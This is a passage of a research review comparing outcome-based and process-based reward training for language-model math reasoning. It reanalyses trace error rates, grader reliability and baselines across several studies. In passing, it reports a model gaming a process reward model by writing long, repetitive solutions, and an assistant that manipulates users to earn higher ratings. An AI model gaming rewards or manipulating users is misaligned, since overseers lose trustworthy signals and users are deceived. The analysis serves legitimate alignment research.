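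Suppose the overlap was that small and both models had the same trace error rate on the shared problems. To produce the average gap of 8.4 points, the outcome-trained model's error rate on the problems only it solved would have to be about 29 points higher than the SFT model's rate on the problems only the SFT model solved. If the overlap was 90%, the difference would have to be about 84 points. Both models probably solved most of the easy problems, so different problem sets are unlikely to explain the whole gap. They could still explain part of it, and the researchers didn't report error rates on the problems both models solved.

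For the reward models, selection probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Using an ORM raised the SFT model's share of correct answers from 77.7% to 85.2%. The additional problems it solved were presumably harder, and correct answers with flawed reasoning tend to be more common on harder problems. The trace error rate fell anyway, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

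The last column of the results table avoids this issue by dividing by the total number of test problems. On that measure, the outcome-trained model trails the SFT model by 7.4 points with majority voting and 8.4 points with an ORM. These figures use the average of the two graders, so they still depend on the grading rule.

### Why a reward model trained on answers came close

Few-shot prompting with ORM-based RL reached a trace error rate of 5.5% without any human labels on steps. Starting from the SFT model, ORM-based RL reached 3.4% and PRM-based RL 3.8%, and their ranges almost coincide. An ORM is trained only on whether answers are right, so it isn't obvious why RL with an ORM should improve the steps.

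The researchers compared the ORM's predictions with human step labels and answer-based labels on 913 steps from 162 solutions. The predictions matched the human labels 85% of the time but matched the answer-based labels, the kind used to train the ORM, only 77% of the time.

For example, a six-step solution might have its first mistake at step 4 and end in a wrong answer. The answer-based labels mark all six steps as incorrect because the final answer is wrong, while the human labels mark steps 1 to 3 as correct and the rest as incorrect. If the ORM judges the steps the same way as the humans, it matches all six human labels but only three of the answer-based labels it was trained on.

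Some of the difference may therefore be unavoidable, since nothing in the first three steps reveals that a mistake is coming. A second comparison, using only the last step of each solution, is more informative. There, the two kinds of label differ only for solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The ORM's predictions still matched the human labels more often, so it must have rejected more than half of these solutions, even though such solutions were labeled correct in its training data.

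Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. They cite the reranking results as support. All the graded solutions had right answers, so a reward model that checked only the answer couldn't have picked out the ones with sounder reasoning.

A later theoretical paper, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a condition for this. It considers a model that reasons in writing before it judges a solution and earns rewards only for its final verdict. The theorem sets a minimum for the information that the written reasoning carries about which steps are right:

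information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known

Suppose right and wrong outcomes are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, which can leave up to 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If they leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the minimum is only 0.03 bits, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. DeepMind's ORM gave scores without writing out its reasoning, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the same intuition does.

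School word problems meet this condition well, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong integer. Uesato and colleagues therefore warn that the result may be specific to mathematics. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may receive higher satisfaction ratings, and those ratings would not train a reward model to penalise the manipulation.

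The GSM8K result may not hold for all mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, which also come from final answers, and it located very few of the errors in MATH solutions that reached the right answer. Locating an error is harder than rejecting a solution, but the difference between the two results is large enough to make the GSM8K result a poor guide to harder problems.

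The similar results for the ORM and the PRM are also weak evidence about the value of step labels. The researchers had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they started the PRM as a copy of the ORM and trained it further at a low learning rate. The ORM had learned from 96 solutions to each training problem, roughly 680,000 in total. A PRM trained on far more step labels might have done better.

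Models with lower trace error may also benefit more from being allowed to decline questions. When the SFT model could decline the 30% of questions with the lowest PRM scores, its share of wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction for few-shot prompting with final-answer RL was about threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model's confidence estimates are better when sound steps and right answers go together, but they didn't test this explanation.

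### Where the 14.0% baseline comes from

In their abstract, Uesato and colleagues report that trace error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% figure is for PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, and they credit it to two earlier Google papers. Their own graders read solutions from ten models, and the results give a range for each model's trace error rate. PaLM's rate is the only one without a range, so PaLM wasn't among the ten.

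*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM with majority voting got 74.4% of GSM8K answers right, so the 25.6% that appears beside the 14.0% is its share of wrong final answers.

The trace error rate probably comes from the other paper and a different model. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, read 50 solutions that reached the right answer, all by LaMDA 137B, an earlier Google model, and described seven as imperfect. Seven out of 50 is exactly 14.0%. The match is strong evidence but not proof, because Uesato and colleagues don't explain how they got their figure.

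If this is the source, the baseline differs from the 3.4% in almost every respect:

- **Graders.** The researchers who wrote the paper examined the traces themselves, and they don't report grading any of them twice.
- **Definition.** "Imperfect" covers more than wrong steps. One trace counts because it adds that a girl will be 12 in three years, which is true but unnecessary. Another writes 60 − 1/3 = 40 where it means that a third of 60 workers quit.
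- **Problems.** LaMDA solved only about 14% of GSM8K, presumably the easier part, while the model with the 3.4% rate solved 87%.
- **Sample size.** With 7 flawed traces out of 50, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 26%.

Even the count of seven is uncertain. Wei and colleagues report in the main text of their paper that two of the 50 solutions reached the right answer by coincidence, but in an appendix they report only one. In the example they print, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculates that 12 went into the cave and gives 12 as its answer, without working out how many are left. The appendix also describes five solutions with minor imperfections, for a total of six, but a caption there gives the total as seven. Counting only solutions with incorrect reasoning would put the rate at 2% or 4%, so the improvement to 3.4% could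 disappear.

The SFT model with majority voting is a fairer baseline from the same experiment. Its trace error rate was 11.4%, and adding ORM-based RL and reranking reduced it to 3.4%. The rate also fell if both graders had to flag a trace (from 4.8% to zero) or if one was enough (from 18.0% to 6.8%). The same pool of graders applied the same instructions to both models.

### Later studies with human graders

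Uesato and colleagues graded traces on only one dataset because recruiting people who could judge the steps was expensive. They also tested several models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, without having those traces graded. The models got between 63% and 68% of the answers wrong, with no clear pattern by type of training.

Dekoninck and colleagues also had people check the reasoning behind correct answers, but they compared o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models differ in far more than whether their training rewarded steps or answers. Lightman and colleagues compared only reward models.

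Arcuschin and colleagues came closer by comparing pairs of thinking and non-thinking models, though no pair included a process-trained model. The thinking models' lower shortcut rates and the SFT model's results after final-answer RL both suggest that rewarding answers need not make the written reasoning worse.

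## Comparisons graded by language models

Several teams have used a language model to grade solutions when comparing outcome-based and process-based training. This lets them grade thousands of solutions, whereas Uesato and colleagues had people read 200 per model. But the results depend on what counts as a flaw, which solutions are graded and how often the grader is wrong. These factors vary so much that some studies report a large gap between the two kinds of training and others report almost none.

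### Rewarding answers or rubric scores

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* builds a training experiment on the six types of flawed solution that reach the right answer. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 9,000 mathematics problems. One copy received a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the other, a reward model compared the whole solution with a rubric for that problem and scored it from 0 to 10. A rubric might give points for checking that a quantity isn't zero before dividing by it, or for showing how each step follows from the last.

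Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the solutions used to train the reward model (some of which it had written itself), and graded the two finished models. The researchers checked 1,320 of its rubric scores by hand and disagreed with only 19. This shows that Gemini applied the rubrics accurately, but not that they covered every flaw.

The main measure is Verified Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions has a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with N = 1,024, the outcome-trained model scored 26.7% (about 8 problems) and the rubric-trained model scored 62.6% (about 19). Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50.

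The researchers designed the training rubrics to catch the six types of flaw, and Gemini's grading prompt lists the same six, so the rubric-trained model was graded on flaws it had been trained to avoid. This is reasonable if those are the flaws that matter, but a grader with another definition might find a smaller improvement. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of using rubrics from the benefit of learning from a much stronger model. To do that, they would have needed Gemini to score solutions without rubrics, which they considered too expensive.

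### How far people agreed with Gemini

To test Gemini as a grader, the researchers had people grade solutions from both models. They don't describe how they chose the solutions, but other details suggest they took four solutions per question from each model and kept those with correct answers. That left 403 from the outcome-trained model and 457 from the rubric-trained model.

The percentages below follow from the paper's published counts but don't appear in the paper. The top two rows split the solutions by model, and the other four split them by source.

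| Solutions | Right answers | Flawed, according to people | Flawed, according to Gemini | Sound solutions that Gemini flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained model | 403 | 37.7% | 45.9% | 41 of 251 |
| Rubric-trained model | 457 | 33.5% | 44.6% | 52 of 304 |
| MATH | 316 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 50 of 272 |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 40.8% | 50.7% | 8 of 42 |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45.3% | 51.7% | 17 of 129 |
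| OlympiadBench | 236 | 52.5% | 57.6% | 18 of 112 |

(The two models' counts add up to 860, but the paper's overall counts add up to 859, so one cell is off by one. People also found 152 flawed solutions by the outcome-trained model, more than the 131 labels in the taxonomy, so the two sets of annotations are probably not the same.)

Gemini flagged 93 of the 555 solutions that people had passed, or 17%, although the researchers write that it "makes very few spurious accusations". Their claim seems to rest on a precision of 98.1%, which treats a sound solution as the positive result and so measures how often people agree when Gemini passes a solution. People disagree with 24% of its flags (93 out of 388). Gemini is much better at catching flaws, and missed only 9 of the 304 flawed solutions.

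False alarms distort the measured rate of flawed solutions more when more of the solutions are sound. On MATH, Gemini caught all 44 flawed solutions but also flagged 50 sound ones, so its rate is more than twice the human rate. On OlympiadBench, it flagged a similar share of sound solutions (16%, compared with 18% on MATH), but fewer solutions were sound and it missed six flawed ones, so its rate is close to the human rate.

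By the human labels, the rubric-trained model is 4.2 percentage points ahead. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 11 points, and it should be wider because several solutions often answer the same question. By Gemini's labels, the gap is only 1.3 points. Correcting both of Gemini's rates with its overall sensitivity and specificity gives 36.3% and 34.7%, a gap of 1.6 points. This is still smaller than the human gap, mainly because Gemini missed eight flawed solutions by the outcome-trained model and only one by the rubric-trained model.

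Gemini graded the rubric-trained model slightly more strictly than people did, which counts against the suspicion that it favours the model it helped to train. The gap between the two models in the human grading may also understate the improvement, because the rubric-trained model answered 139 questions correctly and the outcome-trained model 121, and the extra questions were probably harder.

### More right answers or sounder reasoning

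Verified Pass@N rose from 26.7% to 62.6% while the trace error rate improved by only 4 points, partly because Verified Pass@N also rises when a model gets more answers right.

If both models made the same number of ordinary attempts, the human labels can be used to divide the improvement on them roughly between more right answers and a larger share of right answers that were sound. People accepted 304 of the rubric-trained model's solutions and 251 of the other's, or 21% more. The rubric-trained model got 13% more answers right, and the share of its right answers that were sound was 7% higher in relative terms. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from getting more answers right.

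On the AIME, the researchers report that Verified Pass@1024 was 31.2 points below ordinary Pass@1024 for the outcome-trained model and 21.3 points below for the rubric-trained model. Ordinary Pass@1024, which needs only one right answer, must have been 57.9% for the first model and 83.9% for the second. Among the problems with at least one right answer, the share with an accepted solution rose from 46% to 75%. If that share had stayed at 46%, Verified Pass@1024 would still have reached 38.7%, so about 12 of the 36 points gained in Verified Pass@1024 come from finding right answers to more problems.

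The remaining 24 points also partly reflect the number of right answers, not just the soundness of the reasoning. Suppose 1% of a model's right answers to a problem have sound reasoning. Its chance of at least one sound solution is about 10% if its attempts include 10 right answers and about 63% if they include 100, although its reasoning is no sounder.

A large N also gives the grader more chances to accept a flawed solution. If Gemini had an independent 3% chance of accepting each one, it would accept at least one of 50 flawed solutions to a problem 78% of the time. In practice, its mistakes are probably not independent. The outcome-trained model's Verified Pass@N seems to level off at around N = 64, which suggests that Gemini keeps rejecting the same bad arguments. Still, the AIME result uses 2,048 attempts at each problem, and people checked only 71 AIME solutions.

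### Fewer leaps and more harmless errors

The rubric-trained model's improvement also depends on which types of flaw are counted. The text of *Curing Miracle Steps* gives counts for four of the six types.

| Type of flaw | Outcome-trained | Rubric-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected operational preconditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 | −22% |
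| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 | +76% |

Together, the four types fell by 35%, half as much as Miracle Steps alone. Outcome irrelevance, which covers errors that don't affect the answer, rose. The researchers attribute this to longer solutions, which have more room for small mistakes.

The problem about a point that moves through six rounds of a transformation shows how different two flawed solutions can be. The outcome-trained model miscounted the rounds and got the right answer by luck. The rubric-trained model proved that two rounds return any point to its starting place, so six rounds do too. While then checking its answer by running all six rounds, it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). If every false statement counts as an error, both solutions are flawed, so a trace error rate would show no improvement on this problem.

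The counts also leave out any flawed solution to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. The researchers correctly explain that rubric rewards can't do anything about such solutions, but the solutions are still flawed. They may not be rare, since 17.6% of the solutions with the top score had flawed reasoning in a separate test of the reward model.

Excluding solutions with perfect scores probably favours the rubric-trained model, which learned to get high rubric scores. Suppose each model writes 100 solutions with Miracle Steps, and perfect scores go to 10 of the outcome-trained model's and 40 of the rubric-trained model's. The published counts would be 90 and 60, so the rubric-trained model would appear to have a third fewer when the true numbers are equal. Using counts rather than rates creates a smaller bias against the rubric-trained model, because it had more right answers in which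 to make mistakes.

### Choosing training examples with a PRM

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) kept the reward for right answers and used a PRM only to choose training examples. The model writes eight solutions to each problem and trains on four, split evenly between right and wrong answers where possible. Among the solutions with right answers, the method keeps those with the highest average step scores.

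Adding the PRM's scores directly to the reward worked badly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that scored well, and its accuracy averaged 47.3% on five benchmarks. It averaged 49.9% with rewards for answers alone and 51.7% with the PRM as a filter.

Before any of this training, Claude labeled the reasoning as flawed in 26.28% of the base model's right answers, in a sample of about 2,000 solutions. Dropping the half of the right answers with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter helps only moderately. About 18% of the remaining right answers would still have flawed reasoning (0.2628 × 0.3412 / 0.5).

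Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of the solutions that reached the right answer from the model trained on answers alone, and in 6% of those from the model trained with the filter. Ye and colleagues don't report how many solutions Claude read. The difference of two percentage points would reach twice its standard error only if Claude had read about 1,300 such solutions from each model.

The prompt tells Claude to count skipped steps as flaws and gives it no reference solution. The filtered model writes more steps, so it may have scored better partly because it left less out. Claude flagged so few solutions that it can't have flagged many sound ones, but it may have missed many flaws.

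Ye and colleagues also took problems that both models had solved, sampled eight new continuations from each step, and measured how often they reached the right answer. The filtered model's averages were 9% to 37% higher, depending on the benchmark. But Monte Carlo values like these don't show whether a step is true, and they would also rise if the model writing the continuations had become better at finishing problems.

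### Whether rewarding answers improves the reasoning

Ye and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why outcome rewards can reinforce bad reasoning. Let α be the chance that the model reasons soundly, and ε the chance that unsound reasoning still reaches the right answer. If sound reasoning always succeeds, then:

average reward = α + ε(1 − α)

Under the same assumptions, the trace error rate is the unsound share of the right answers:

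trace error rate = ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α))

Suppose α is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. The average reward is 0.55 and the trace error rate is 9%. If training raises α to 0.6, the reward rises to 0.64 and the trace error rate falls to 6%. If training instead raises ε to 0.28, because the model gets better at guessing, the reward also rises to 0.64, but the trace error rate rises to 22%. The reward is the same in both cases, so whether the trace error rate falls or rises depends on which change is easier for the model to learn.

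In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding right answers does improve reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning and so is rewarded more on average. They measure the improvement with CoT-Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. This is essentially the same as Verified Pass@N. On AIME problems, a base model with enough attempts caught up with its outcome-trained version in ordinary Pass@K but stayed behind in CoT-Pass@K.

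Their judge was a small DeepSeek reasoning model that read each solution several times. They report results under three rules, which pass a solution if the judge accepts it on at least one reading, on most readings, or on all of them. The choice of rule can matter a great deal when K is large. Suppose the judge accepts a flawed solution 10% of the time, independently on each of three readings. The solution passes 27% of the time if one acceptance is enough, 2.8% if a majority is needed, and 0.1% if all three readings must accept it. If a problem has 50 solutions with the right answer but flawed reasoning, the chance that at least one passes is almost 100%, 76% and 5%, respectively.

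Ye and colleagues' figures fit this argument. Claude found flaws in 26% of the base model's right answers and in 8% after training on answers alone. That 18-point drop is far bigger than the extra 2 points from the filter, but the two audits may have used different problems and versions of Claude, so the true drop is uncertain. Wen and colleagues compared an outcome-trained model only with its base model, so their result doesn't show whether process-based training would have done better.

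### Two results on MATH-500

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models rarely reached correct answers in mathematics through flawed reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare several models' solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, with the reference solutions. They describe the rate of such mismatches as "extremely low" for every model. They attribute this to the large number of possible answers to a mathematics problem, which makes bad reasoning unlikely to arrive at the right one.

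The MATH solutions in *Curing Miracle Steps* answer 50 of the same 500 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in both studies, flagged 29.7% of the right answers. The choice of problems can't explain much of the difference between the two studies' results unless the 50 were unusually hard.

The prompts are a more likely cause. *Curing Miracle Steps* prompts Gemini to look for "errors, logical flaws, or imprecise points" and gives it detailed descriptions of six types of flaw. A judge that only compares a solution with a reference might not flag the solution for dividing by *x* without ruling out zero, especially if the reference does the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues don't print their mathematics prompt, so readers can't check how strict it was.

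Gemini's false alarms explain only part of the contrast, because human annotators also found flaws in 13.9% of the MATH solutions. The annotators used the same six types, so a strict definition could explain some of the rest. Differences between the models could too, because a model with 4 billion parameters probably reaches right answers through bad reasoning more often than a stronger one.

A reference can also make a judge more accurate. In another test, Wang, Wang and colleagues had language models decide whether 49 critiques of chatbot responses were correct. Gemini was right about 36 of them when it judged alone and 45 when it compared their main points with a human critique. GPT-4o mini improved from 13 to 36. The low rate on MATH-500 may therefore be more accurate for those models, or the judge may have accepted anything that resembled the reference. Running both prompts on the same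 human-labelled solutions would help show which explanation is right.

### Process rewards for a very small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which are rewards that a program can check. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They compared it with a reward for the final answer and with mixtures of the two.

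| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

Process-only training gave the most right answers but the fewest valid traces. Its solutions differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for outcome-only training. They often repeated or contradicted themselves, perhaps because the model earned credit for each matching step even when the steps didn't fit together. The abstract contradicts these results, saying that process-only training produced more valid steps than outcome-only training and solutions closer in length to the reference.

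These figures are too uncertain to rank the rewards. The accuracy figures cover all 1,319 test problems, but the other two columns cover only 45, so the valid traces number about 10, 18 and 27. The differences between process-only and outcome-only training, and between outcome-only training and the mixture, could both be due to chance. Palandye and colleagues also trained each model only once.

The results also can't serve as trace error rates, because the 45 solutions include wrong answers. Palandye and colleagues had GPT-4o label error types, but they don't specify who or what decided whether a trace was valid. Their "CoT-Pass@1" figure measures only whether the final answer is right.

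The two rewards also overlap. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the final answer, so the process reward credits correct answers as well as correct steps. This may partly explain why it produced more correct answers.

### Reward models that give the wrong reasons

A similar problem affects reward models that write a critique comparing two responses and pick the better response. With only two options, a guess is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. They counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with a human one, so it could fail by being wrong, by dwelling on minor points or by giving a good reason that the human hadn't mentioned.

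Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure this more finely in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split each human explanation into separate reasons, and a language model counts how many of them the reward model also gave. Each of the reward model's reasons can match only one human reason. In one example, a human comparing two sets of advertisements gave four reasons. Three were faults in the rejected set, such as breaking a 100-character limit, and one was a fault in the preferred set. OpenAI's o3 gave three of the four. The smaller o3-mini chose the same set but gave none of the four reasons, and instead praised the set's emojis.

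They then trained a reward model to give better reasons. The reward depends on how many of the human's reasons the model matches and how early the matches appear in its list. If the human gave four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the model picks the wrong response, the reward is zero.

With this training, the model gave 37% of the human reasons, compared with 25% when trained on the choice alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues also report that training on the choice alone lowered this share. But the measure doesn't penalize false reasons. A model that gives all four human reasons and invents a fifth scores 100%, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. The training reward also closely resembles the test, as it did with the rubrics.

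### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the studies that compared outcome-based with process-based training. Process-based training here covers imitation of human solutions, rubric scores, PRM filtering and rewards for matching reasons. A positive gap means process-based training did better.

| Study | Grader | What the grader counted | Denominator | Outcome-based, then process-based | Gap in points |
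|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Two people per trace, averaged | Traces with a major mistake | Right answers | 19.8%, 11.4% | 8.4 |
| *Curing Miracle Steps* | People | Flawed solutions | Right answers | 37.7%, 33.5% | 4.2 |
| *Curing Miracle Steps* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flawed solutions | Right answers | 45.9%, 44.6% | 1.3 |
| *Curing Miracle Steps* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Problems with an accepted solution in 1,024 attempts | AIME 2024 problems | 26.7%, 62.6% | 35.9 |
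| Ye and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flawed solutions, including those with skipped steps | Right answers | 8%, 6% | 2 |
| Palandye and colleagues, process only | Not stated | Valid traces | 45 solutions, right or wrong | 40%, 22% | −18 |
| Palandye and colleagues, 90% process | Not stated | Valid traces | 45 solutions, right or wrong | 40%, 60% | 20 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | A language model | Human reasons that the model also gave | All human reasons | 25%, 37% | 12 |
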